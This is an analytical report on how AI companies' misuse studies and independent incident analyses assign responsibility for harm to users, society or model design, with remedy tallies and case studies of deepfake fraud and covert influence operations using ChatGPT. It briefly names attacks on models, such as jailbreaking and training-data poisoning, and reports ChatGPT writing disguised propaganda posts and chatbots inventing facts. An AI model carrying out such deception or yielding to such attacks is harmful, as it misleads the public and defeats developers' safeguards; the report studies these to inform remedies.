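# How AI companies' studies of misuse divide responsibility between users, society and model design

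## What these studies are and where a remedy can be placed

A company misuse study is a paper, report or post in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer describes harm people do with AI systems, its own or others'. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has issued such reports since early 2024. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes them too, as do Google and Microsoft. The companies also say or imply who should address the harm: users, governments, social media platforms, or the companies themselves, by changing their models. Academics and civil-society groups study the same harms and sometimes conclude that someone else should address them.

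This report compares cases involving six harms, ranging from political deception to emotional dependence on a chatbot. The cases were chosen rather than sampled, so a count across them cannot represent everything the industry publishes.

### Who writes them, and for whom

Threat reports come from investigators whom a company employs to find people abusing its products. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its team detects suspicious activity, identifies who is behind it where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. The team then uses what it learned to improve policies, product safeguards and classifiers (programs that flag forbidden content or behaviour), and shares findings with governments and other investigators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud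 and biological misuse. The team warns that these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

The team hopes to reach other developers, governments and civil society. OpenAI adds the general public to that list in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), an account of two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI also briefs journalists. Its investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters that a Chinese campaign against the Communist Party's critics was "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

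Research papers on incidents, such as Google's 2024 study of reported misuse, gather many cases and sort them. In another, Anthropic matched the actions of users behind 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a long-standing catalogue of attackers' techniques. It published part of the results in the telecoms company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which security professionals read.

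Analyses of user conversations start from ordinary use rather than from banned accounts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It is an academic paper, and the people who design AI assistants are best placed to use it.

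Policy papers are written for lawmakers. In *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2024), introduced a 42-page paper from the company and called for faster action from policymakers, civil society and the technology industry. He highlighted three requests: a federal statute against "deepfake fraud" (fraud with realistic fake media), a requirement that AI providers label synthetic content, and updated laws on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

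The remedies proposed in a study depend partly on what kind of study it is. An investigations team can use bans and classifiers but probably does not decide how the next model is trained, while a company president writing to Congress will naturally ask for laws. A company's threat reports alone are therefore a poor guide to everything it thinks should be done.

An analysis is independent if the developer neither employs its authors nor controls its findings. Work that used a developer's money or data can still qualify, but readers should know about that support. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) thanked OpenAI for "institutional support" in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, but their essay still counts as independent. *Who's in Charge?* does not, because two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The other two worked outside it, mainly at the University of Toronto, and the conversations studied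 were Anthropic's.

### What the word "misuse" does

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system in a way that may cause harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines it similarly, as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. It acknowledges that the concept is "contentious and political" because people disagree about what is harmful. Google's researchers wrote their own definition.

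An intention has to belong to somebody, so an account of misuse based on intention starts with a person. Threat reports follow the same order. Both cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) begin with a section headed "Actor" and end with one headed "Impact".

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this framing narrows the search for remedies. Someone who looks for misuse tends to focus on the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology, and so to choose measures that act on that step: ethical guidelines for users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of the culprit. The chain is often much longer and offers more points at which to intervene. They ask for a "structural" view alongside the usual categories of misuse and accident, which includes the incentives and competition under which people build and use AI.

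Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, went further and asked people to stop using the pair without caveats. "X-risk" means existential risk, here the risk that AI wipes out humanity. He argued that "accident" absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that they set out to do evil, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects negligence, which neither word covers, with somewhat selfish people accepting a little more risk to everyone in return for a large gain to themselves. He was writing about extinction, so applying his point to fraud or fake images is an inference, but the same gap exists there because a company can foresee that customers will abuse a feature and ship it anyway.

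Replying to Krueger's post, a commenter called zeshen argued that the distinction helps in choosing remedies, and gave guns as an example. If an actor fires a real gun instead of a prop, the remedy is a better safety protocol; for a school shooting it may be legislation and security; for war, better international relations. Krueger allowed that this might be useful "in some very limited contexts" but said that AI is very unlike guns. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, denied that calling something an "accident" excuses anyone, since a presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought the complaint applied better to "structural", which to him sounds as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called that a good point, though he still feared that blaming developers would lead people to think they need only be more careful.

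Intent seems to matter when choosing a remedy. A warning label may help a confused user but won't stop a fraudster. But zeshen also cautions in a comment that blaming the immediate cause of a harm is often misleading, which is easy to overlook in a study of misuse.

The sociologist Gina Neff had examined the same habit from a different angle. *From Bad Users and Failed Uses to Responsible Technologies* (Neff, 2020), her conference paper of February 2020, called for a larger toolkit for AI ethics. In a talk at Oxford a few days earlier, Neff described a workshop where about forty experts had half an hour to name cases of AI that had not performed as promised. They named 27. She sorted the explanations into five groups: biased data, growing pains, mismatched expectations, a public that misunderstands AI, and "bad users", as when people say that good police departments use predictive software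 ethically and bad ones do not.

Neff objected that people, not designers, finish a technology by using it in workplaces with their own routines and rewards. A bad use is therefore partly a fact about the technology, but not every remedy has to be a redesign. Neff wanted case studies of AI in use and a search for the organisational routines that make responsible use more likely.

Some users in *Who's in Charge?* let Claude script their messages to a partner, sent them, and regretted it. Sharma and colleagues found harm in these cases but no wrongdoing by the users, so the term "company misuse study" has to cover more than misuse.

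### Cause, duty and liability

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsibility". Three bear directly on remedies. The fourth, moral responsibility, concerns who deserves blame, and people can often agree on a remedy without settling that question.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By this test, most harms have many causes, which can include both the model and the person who typed the prompt.

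Role-responsibility is the duty that comes with a position, including the duty to prevent harm. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military AI, expresses it with a borrowed question, "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" Porter and colleagues hold that a fair duty is clearly stated, suits its context, is within the actor's power, and does not conflict with the actor's other duties. People can have a duty to prevent harm they did not cause, as firefighters do.

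Liability arises after the harm and means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In negligence law, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm of the kind the duty covers.

Cause, duty and liability can fall on different people, as a death in Arizona in 2018 shows. An Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off because they feared a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. People throughout the company shared in the causes and the duties, but only the safety driver was held criminally liable, pleading guilty to endangerment. Porter and colleagues call a person in that position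 a "liability sink", meaning the nearest human, who bears the liability for harm that others helped cause.

Company authors can likewise answer one question and leave the rest unanswered. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI names the operators as the cause and takes on the duty of finding and banning them. It also asks industry, governments, civil society and the public to "remain alert", but does not discuss liability. Smith wants fraudsters prosecuted and accepts that technology companies have a duty to build safeguards, but his foreword does not discuss what an AI provider might owe a victim.

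OpenAI gives a reason for spreading the duty. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models. OpenAI's 2025 report of the same title, published about eight months earlier, says that "AI is only one part of the overall ecosystem". This is surely right about causes, but it leaves open how much of the duty belongs to the part that OpenAI controls.

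### Six places for a remedy

A remedy is an action that a document reports, recommends or requests to reduce a harm. Suppose a man copies a young woman's voice from a video she posted, calls her father, and uses the copy to plead for bail money. At least six changes could keep the father from losing his savings.

| Place | What belongs there | In the scam call |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Changes to training data, training method or the capabilities a model has on release | The developer releases a speech model that has a fixed set of voices and cannot copy a new one |
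| Safeguards around the model | Filters, classifiers, default settings and age limits that leave the model itself unaltered | The app copies a voice only after its owner has read out a sentence of consent |
| Accounts | Bans, limits on access, passing information about offenders to others | The company closes the caller's account and gives his payment details to the police |
| Provenance and disclosure | Technical evidence of how someone made a recording or image, such as a watermark; rules on telling the audience about AI | An inaudible watermark lets the phone company recognise synthetic speech and warn the father |
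| Users and the public | AI literacy (knowing what AI systems do and how to judge their output); prebunking (warning people about a trick before they meet it) | The father has heard of such calls, hangs up and rings his daughter's own number |
| Law and other institutions | Statutes, courts, police, banks, platforms, schools | Prosecutors can use a fraud statute that covers cloned voices; the bank holds large transfers for a day |

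These remedies differ most in who has to get something right, and when. The developer can change the model months before the call, whereas the father has to think clearly during it, while hearing what sounds like his daughter crying. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty should lie within the actor's power, and by that standard a plan that relies mainly on the father looks weak. Bans also usually come late, because someone must first notice the abuse.

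The first two places look the same to a customer, because both lead to a refusal. The difference matters when people can download a model and run it themselves. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. For version 2.0, the developers instead removed sexual material from the training data, which makes the model itself worse at producing such images, whoever runs it.

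Changing a model to prevent misuse can also prevent good uses. A speech model that cannot copy voices cannot help a patient who is about to lose her voice and wants to keep the sound of it. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which a restriction may reduce good uses more than bad ones. They accept restrictions on capabilities when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted. Independent authors, then, can also treat changes to the model as needing special justification.

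### Counting the remedies

A remedy count tallies the distinct remedies in a document by these six places, counting each remedy once even if it appears several times. Each remedy gets one of three marks: done by the company, asked of others, or named as insufficient or a last resort. For example, if a developer wrote that filtering its training data could never stop voice scams, the filtering would count as a remedy at the model and get the third mark, because the developer described it as insufficient.

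This report classifies each remedy by what it changes, not by the company's own heading. For example, the first of six areas in Microsoft's *Combating abusive AI-generated content* (2024) is "a strong safety architecture", to apply at the level of platform, model and application. It includes classifiers, the blocking of abusive prompts, rapid bans, automated testing, and attacks by testers on Microsoft's own systems. None of these alters a model, although Microsoft names the model level. The classifiers and blocks are safeguards around the model, and the bans belong with accounts. Testing finds faults but doesn't fix them, so it counts only through the changes the company then makes.

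A law that would compel one of the other remedies counts as that remedy. Smith's proposed deepfake fraud statute counts as law, but his request that Congress require AI providers to label synthetic content counts as provenance. Microsoft also reports attaching such labels to images from some of its own products, so provenance is marked both "done" and "asked".

The method is crude in that it counts a passing sentence about public education the same as a chapter on criminal law. It also does not measure whether any remedy works.

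A remedy count also cannot show with a single figure whether companies call for changes to their models. A narrow count includes only changes to the model itself, the first place in the table, while a wide count adds the safeguards around it. Anthropic's description of what follows a threat investigation mentions improved classifiers and product safeguards, so it scores zero on the narrow count and at least two on the wide one. There is a fair case for the wide count, because a company that builds a better filter has changed its product and accepted a duty, rather than only telling users to behave. The case for the narrow count is that the capability is still there if the filter fails or somebody steals the model. The two counts measure different things, so a remedy count needs both figures.

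Some entries could fit either category. In the longer version of its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic reports having updated "the classifiers built into Claude" to detect the highest-risk actors. This report counts the update as a safeguard, so it adds only to the wide count. Although "built into" suggests a change to the model, a classifier that watches for dangerous users can leave the trained model unchanged, and Anthropic does not mention retraining in connection with the update.

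## Google's 2024 study of reported misuse and its independent counterparts

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined how people were abusing generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. It analysed 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, at Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online manipulation, and at Google.org, the company's charitable arm. They found cases by hand and with a proprietary tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. Two of the researchers read every report independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

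The study's account of misuse is now out of date. Its newest cases are from early 2024, most of its cases involved models that took only typed prompts, and the study anticipated new kinds of abuse once people could prompt models with images and video. Its discussion of remedies is still worth reading closely because it covers nearly every place where a remedy can be applied, including the model.

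### Ordinary capabilities, little skill

Marchal and colleagues sorted the tactics into two families, exploitation and compromise. Exploitation means using a model's capabilities for a bad purpose, as when someone sent voters in New Hampshire automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Compromise means attacking the system itself, such as by "jailbreaking" it (getting round its restrictions) or corrupting its training data. Nearly nine in ten cases were exploitation. Most of the compromise cases were demonstrations by researchers, and the team found only two outside research: a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to spoil any model trained on them, and FreedomGPT, a chatbot that offered uncensored answers. The team cautions that other attacks may have gone unreported.

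Impersonation was the most common tactic. The most common goal was to sway public opinion (27%), followed by profit (21%) and fraud (18%), while harassment made up about 6%. The paper describes these figures as shares of all reported cases, but they match a table of 249 pairings of a tactic with a goal. One case could contribute several pairings, so the figures are best read as a rough ranking.

In one fraud, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call in which all his colleagues were fake. In most of the profit cases, people mass-produced low-quality AI-written books and articles to sell on Amazon or to earn advertising money, though some sold sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

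Few of these schemes required technical skill, and some broke no rule. Consultants working for a Philadelphia sheriff fabricated flattering news stories for her campaign website. Activists recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress for gun control. Marchal and colleagues describe uses like these as "neither overtly malicious" nor plainly against the tools' terms of service, but potentially very harmful. Account enforcement does little to address them, since a company can hardly ban customers for uses its terms allow.

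### What the definition leaves out

Marchal and colleagues define misuse as "the deliberate use of generative AI tools by individuals and organisations" for actions that may cause harm, together with attacks on the tools. They exclude accidents and harm caused by a system's malfunctions or limitations "without a discernible actor involved". Their examples are a model that invents facts and one that produces biased output.

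This is a sensible boundary for a study of tactics, because a chatbot that invents a fact is not using a tactic. But it limits what the study can show about responsibility. The dataset includes only cases in which someone did something with a tool, so it excludes a case where a chatbot gives a sick person dangerous advice that nobody tried to elicit. The 191 cases therefore could not have shown that careless training or a hurried release was the most common cause of harm, even if it was.

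The remaining cases still depend on some design decisions. A fraudster can clone a voice only if somebody has released a model that clones voices. Marchal and colleagues come close to this point when they observe that many common forms of misuse rely on capabilities that developers are "actively working to enhance", such as photorealism. But they did not record each developer's precautions, so the study can't show whether careful developers saw less misuse than careless ones.

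### The paper's remedies, one by one

Marchal and colleagues begin their discussion section by writing that technical weaknesses in models make some abuses worse, including sexual images made without consent, and that developers are trying to fix those weaknesses. Their two examples are removing toxic content from training data, which changes the model, and restricting prompts that violate a tool's terms, which is a safeguard around the model. They don't say which companies do this, how thoroughly, or with what success.

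Marchal and colleagues then turn to deception. A phishing scam works because people reasonably expect the messages and voices they encounter to be genuine. The researchers locate this weakness in society rather than in the software, and conclude that while technical measures may help, "non-technical, user-facing interventions are necessary". Their example is prebunking, which means warning people about a trick before they encounter it. In support they cite an experiment on social media misinformation. Beth Goldberg of Jigsaw co-wrote both that study and the Google paper, so the company's researchers were recommending a method that a colleague had helped to test. That does not count against the method, but resisting a misleading video is different from resisting a call in your daughter's voice, and the researchers say only that prebunking "could be usefully extended" to such cases.

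"Necessary" seems too strong here. A voice-cloning scam exploits both trust and the cloned voice, and would fail if either were missing. Both are therefore causes by the legal test that Porter and colleagues use. Marchal and colleagues may be right that changing people's expectations is cheaper or more realistic than withholding the capability, but they don't argue for this.

They are less enthusiastic about technical evidence. Watermarks and tools that detect synthetic media "offer promise" but are "far from panaceas", because people who want to deceive will adapt (the next section examines how well these methods work). Restrictions on model capabilities and usage come last. These "may be warranted" when the risk of misuse is high and other measures are insufficient, a position for which they cite Anderljung and Hazell, who set much the same conditions. Marchal and colleagues do not say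 which of the tactics they identify, if any, meets these conditions. Impersonation would be an obvious candidate, because it is the most common tactic in their data and they consider the technical defences against it imperfect.

The paper contains seven distinct remedies, none of which is a law. Two of them, cleaning the training data and restricting capabilities, change the model. A broader count would also include restricting prompts, for a total of three.

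### The same cases in a blog post

On 2 August 2024, the paper's two lead authors presented it to a general audience on Google DeepMind's website in *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024). They first propose "broad generative AI literacy campaigns", a phrase that does not appear in the paper's discussion of remedies, then better ways to protect the public from bad actors, and then prebunking.

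They then list what Google was already doing. YouTube had begun requiring creators to disclose when realistic content was synthetic or meaningfully altered, and Google had introduced a similar rule for election advertisements. It had joined the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops tamper-resistant metadata showing how a file was made and edited. It was building SynthID, its technology for identifying AI-generated content, into more products. Jigsaw had made prebunking videos. Google was also improving its red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

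The post omits the possibility of restricting capabilities, the cleaning of training data, and the warning that watermarks are not a complete solution. It also has seven remedies, but four concern provenance or disclosure and two concern the public. Its narrow count is zero and its wide count is one, for a general statement that teams across Google were using the research to develop "better safeguards".

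Marchal and Xu's post does not mention that Google's own researchers thought developers might sometimes need to withhold a capability. A short post for the public has to leave things out, and the two are candid in other respects. They warn that press reports favour sensational incidents, and add that older methods of manipulation still seemed to be more common than AI.

### Counting failures instead of tactics

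For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined 499 incidents involving generative AI from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They worked backwards from the harm in each incident, recording who suffered, what the harm was, and which of 14 "failure modes" contributed. An incident did not need a deliberate misuser to be included, so the sample contains many events that Google's definition excludes. The study is independent in the sense used here, although Meta, which develops AI models, paid for part of it.

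Failures in use were the most common, with 301 occurrences, including 198 of malicious use, but another 239 occurred at earlier stages. Design had 112, mostly cases of developers collecting or using data without people's informed consent. Development and evaluation had 118, including 56 cases of models producing made-up facts, and release had 9. An incident could involve several failures, so the occurrences add up to more than the 499 incidents.

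The coding rule probably favours the user as the explanation for harm. Li and colleagues looked for the issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm", which favours the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised the same habit in discussions of misuse. Li and colleagues also counted a failure of safety guardrails only where a safety feature had failed or caused a new problem, and found 13 such failures. They presumably coded the misuse of a tool that never had guardrails as malicious use alone.

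Li and colleagues' most important finding is that most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system, such as the unknowing subject of a fake image, or magazines that closed their submission pages because AI-written stories had overwhelmed the editors. They think this weakens accountability. Someone who chooses to use a technology for its benefits usually also accepts its risks, but here the user gets the benefit and an outsider bears the harm, often with no recourse except a slow lawsuit. Developers therefore have little reason to protect outsiders, and Li and colleagues conclude that external bodies will probably have to reward or enforce such protection.

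Their first recommendation, basic AI literacy, is therefore a little surprising. They reason that harm often requires two failures together, so preventing one may be enough. A Canadian lawyer cited nonexistent cases in a divorce dispute and later said she hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make things up. The model invented the cases and she didn't check them, which she might have done had she known more about it. The argument suits what they call improper use, where professionals fail to review the output, but there were only 23 such cases, compared with 198 of malicious use. Against malicious use, literacy can help only the intended victim. They recognise a similar limit in safety labels on AI products, which people who never use the products are unlikely to see.

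They also want regulation of tools for creating sexual deepfakes, restrictions on access to those tools, tracking of where content came from, and detection of synthetic media. They are more hopeful than Google's researchers about tracking and detection, which they argue could "effectively" mitigate deepfake scams, fraud and extortion.

None of the eight remedies changes a model or adds a safeguard around one, so both counts are zero. The paper comes closest when it notes that no regulation requires "nudification" apps to verify that the person in a picture has consented. Reading this as a request for consent checks would raise the wide count to one.

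In their abstract of May 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that use-related issues had "caused" most incidents. In the version published that October, they wrote instead that most incidents were "associated with" use-related failures, a more cautious claim that suits the evidence better. But in the new abstract they also call for strategies that "center responsible use", which puts slightly more weight on the user.

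The group later asked members of the public who should deal with the risks. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), 960 people in the United States answered in their own words and could name more than one party. Governments and regulators came up in 48.9% of answers and AI companies in 46.7%, often with the explanation "They built it". Only 11.6% named end users. The researchers recruited online, and 93% of participants already used generative AI, so the sample does not represent Americans in general. The researchers warn against "assigning responsibility without power". They still favour AI literacy, but think companies, governments and schools should provide it, and they want products that make it easier for users to check the output.

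### When the developer intends the harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Its author, Hoffmann (2025), covers AI of every kind, including search engines and driver assistance, and sorts incidents by how the harm came about. She distinguishes six mechanisms:

- Harm by design: the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose.
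- Misuse: a user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions.
- Attacks: somebody breaks into or manipulates the system.
- AI failures: the system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased output.
- Failures of human oversight: the person supervising the system does not catch its mistakes.
- Integration harm: a working system does damage because of where an organisation has put it.

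Starbucks's scheduling software is an example of integration harm. It matched staff to predicted customer traffic, as intended, and gave employees erratic hours on short notice.

Most discussions of misuse leave out harm by design, which is harm that a system is built to do. Google's researchers classified paid "undressing services" as misuse for profit. For Hoffmann, an app built for this purpose is not being misused, because its developer and its users want the same thing. By contrast, members of the forum 4chan misused ElevenLabs' voice generator in 2023 to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. The two kinds of harm call for different remedies. Legislators can prohibit a system that exists to do unacceptable harm, whereas the maker of a general-purpose voice generator has to stop some customers without losing the rest.

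Outsiders often cannot tell whether somebody misused an existing model or built one for the purpose. Hoffmann tested her categories on a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and in 48 of them she could not determine which had happened. She also accepts that intention is a matter of degree, and that many incidents result from negligence or even "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". In doubtful cases she assumes that the harm was unintentional, so a developer who foresaw the abuse and released the product anyway will tend to appear among the unintentional cases unless someone can prove intent. Krueger found much the same gap between "accident" and "misuse".

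Hoffmann, though an independent author, sees limits to what developers can do about misuse itself. She writes that they can limit harmful output and restrict access to their most capable models, but they cannot foresee every abuse, and a guardrail that stops a model from writing phishing emails will probably stop it from writing other emails too. In her words, "Technical fixes alone will not eliminate misuse risks." She bases this on the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, from later work by Anderljung and Hazell with a third author. Google's researchers had cited the same line of work to support restricting capabilities, while Hoffmann cites it for the drawbacks of doing so, and both readings are fair.

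Her examples, emails and computer code, are hard cases because a harmful request looks just like a harmless one. The objection is weaker where a capability has few good uses, or where a developer can remove only the dangerous part. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) links the misuse of video generators to company decisions such as training photorealistic models without effectively filtering out sexual material, and argues that making misuse harder reduces harm even when it can't prevent all of it.

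Hoffmann proposes changes to system design mainly to address other mechanisms of harm. To prevent integration harm, she wants organisations to assess a system's likely effects before deploying it, consult the people affected, and adjust the algorithm in response. She doubts that patching a model will do much against attacks, and recommends backups so that no important decision rests on a single input. When driver-assistance systems hand back control less than a second before a crash, she partly blames the manufacturer's interface. She is wary of AI literacy because she found research in which people with more of it distrusted the machine too much and made less accurate decisions.

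### The four counts side by side

Applying the rule to all four documents takes some judgement. The table leaves out monitoring and incident reporting, as it does testing. This underrepresents Hoffmann's proposals, which include a mandatory system for reporting incidents as a priority for policymakers. It also omits the shared, anonymised data that Google's researchers wanted, like that used in aviation safety. "Done" includes measures that a document describes as under way.

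| Place of remedy | Marchal and colleagues | Marchal and Xu | Li and colleagues | Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 2 (1 done, 1 last resort) | 0 | 0 | 2 (1 asked, 1 insufficient) |
| Safeguards around the model | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 0 | 4 (2 asked, 2 insufficient) |
| Accounts | 1 (last resort) | 0 | 1 (asked) | 1 (asked) |
| Provenance and disclosure | 2 (insufficient) | 4 (done) | 2 (asked) | 0 |
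| Users and the public | 1 (asked) | 2 (1 asked, 1 asked and done) | 2 (1 asked, 1 insufficient) | 1 (insufficient) |
| Law and other institutions | 0 | 0 | 3 (2 asked, 1 insufficient) | 3 (asked) |
| Narrow count | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wide count | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Hoffmann's wide count is high because she covers a lot of ground. Of her remedies for misuse alone, only the guardrails count towards it, so for those remedies her narrow count is zero and her wide count is one, the same as for Google's blog post. The two groups of documents differ more clearly on law and institutions than on the model, since both independent documents ask for action on law and institutions and neither of Google's does.

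### How far definitions and samples explain the differences

Definitions explain most of the disagreement about causes. Google's dataset includes only cases with a deliberate actor. Among the 499 generative AI incidents, use-related failures predominate, but other failures also occur. In Hoffmann's random sample, which covers AI of all kinds, AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 of 200 incidents, and most incidents were unintentional. Li and colleagues noticed the same pattern when they compared their results with an analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents, which were not limited to generative AI. Most harms in that analysis were not malicious, and they fell mainly on the person using the system. These findings are compatible because the proportions depend on how many accidents, such as a car failing to detect a parked fire truck, and how many deliberate abuses,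 such as fraud with a cloned voice, each study includes.

All of these studies also rely heavily on press reports, and reporters prefer surprising stories with a culprit. The independent studies confirm one another less than their number might suggest, because Hoffmann and the Carnegie Mellon group both drew on the AI Incident Database.

Press reports also often fail to identify the model, which limits the possible remedies. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined how people and companies had responded to all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. In 9.4% of them, nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system, and 80% of those cases involved deepfakes. The same cases prompted the strongest demands for legislation. This makes sense, because victims who do not know whose model produced a picture can still ask their representatives for a law, even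 though they cannot ask the developer to retrain the model.

Knowing which company was involved did not necessarily lead to a response. Incidents in which one organisation had both developed and deployed the system made up almost 45% of the database, but only 33% of the incidents with a recorded response. Only 48 incidents had a recorded response, so that 33% is about 16 cases. When journalists or regulators did get a comment, it often blamed the user or a third party. For example, after an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could have tailored it to their own practice. Anyone who builds a dataset from such reports will learn more about what users did than about what developers could have done.

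The sample of cases does not explain either group's choice of remedies. Google's paper and blog post use the same 191 cases and have the same two lead authors, but by the narrow count the paper recommends two model changes and the blog post recommends none. The Carnegie Mellon group identified 230 failures in design, development and evaluation, but recommended no changes to any model.

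## Political deception: account bans, labels and watermarks

Swaying public opinion was the most common goal in the cases that Google's researchers collected for their 2024 study. OpenAI published three reports in June, August and October 2026 on covert influence operations, in which people try to shape opinion or politics while hiding who they are and what they want. OpenAI can read what these people typed into ChatGPT, so the reports give an unusually close view of what the model did for them, and some basis for judging whether a different model would have stopped them.

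### A think tank and its promoters

The August report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes a single operation. The users of a cluster of ChatGPT accounts wrote their prompts in Russian. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so they connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. They mostly asked for short social media posts in English, and they told ChatGPT to avoid wording that might reveal they were Russian.

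Many of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. Its website has research articles, polemical reports on countries such as France and Germany, and a "sovereignty index" that OpenAI considers slanted in Russia's favour.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly for publicity. They posted its text on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, sometimes under the institute's name and sometimes from accounts that posed as ordinary readers. They also had it write replies to real Substack authors, usually asking them to follow the institute. One operator used it for German posts on a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another had it draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarise their posts in Russian.

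OpenAI examined 36 of the website's articles, which did not come from ChatGPT, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong name. A piece about migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another article called a German government "the Svetofor coalition", probably because a machine translator had left the Slavic word for "traffic light" untranslated. Germans had nicknamed that government the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours. The site also listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the think tank's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

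The operation's posts typically got few views, although its Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which measures reach in six categories. Category One means activity on a single platform with no sign of spreading, and Category Three means activity on several platforms with some sign that real audiences noticed. Reach is easier to observe than whether anyone believed the material.

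The institute "strongly rejects" a Le Monde article that drew on OpenAI's findings, according to a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The evidence about what the account holders did is therefore much stronger than the evidence about who runs the institute.

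OpenAI banned the accounts and published its findings. It reported that AI was a supporting tool in a larger effort to create false authority, and that the use of AI had helped expose the rest of that effort. It did not discuss whether ChatGPT should have written the posts.

### Electricity bills, false bylines and a school in Lima

OpenAI said the first cluster in the June report was probably run by a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team asked for comments and comic strips arguing that data centres were pushing up ordinary Americans' electricity bills, and posted them beside links to genuine news stories. The second cluster produced cartoons and comments against American tariffs and technology policy, with instructions to show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI rated the activity Category One.

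OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it depends on new data centres and because some accounts in the wider network had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data was compromised. It acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns. The foreign campaign is distinct from the argument about electricity prices, which Americans were having anyway.

The operations in the October report reached further. Russian operators targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They ran a supposed research centre through an invented woman called Mia Clark, and its local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima in the name of the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom some Ukrainians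 admire and many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news story about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, its highest rating so far. NPR attributed the rating to the politician's response. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, also cited fact-checks and official denials. In one case, the group circulated a fake recording of an employee of Bolivia's state water company saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

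ChatGPT did surprisingly little of the campaign's work. The Russian operators mainly used it to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign material. They also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against taking their claims of success at face value. The rating covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't measure ChatGPT's contribution.

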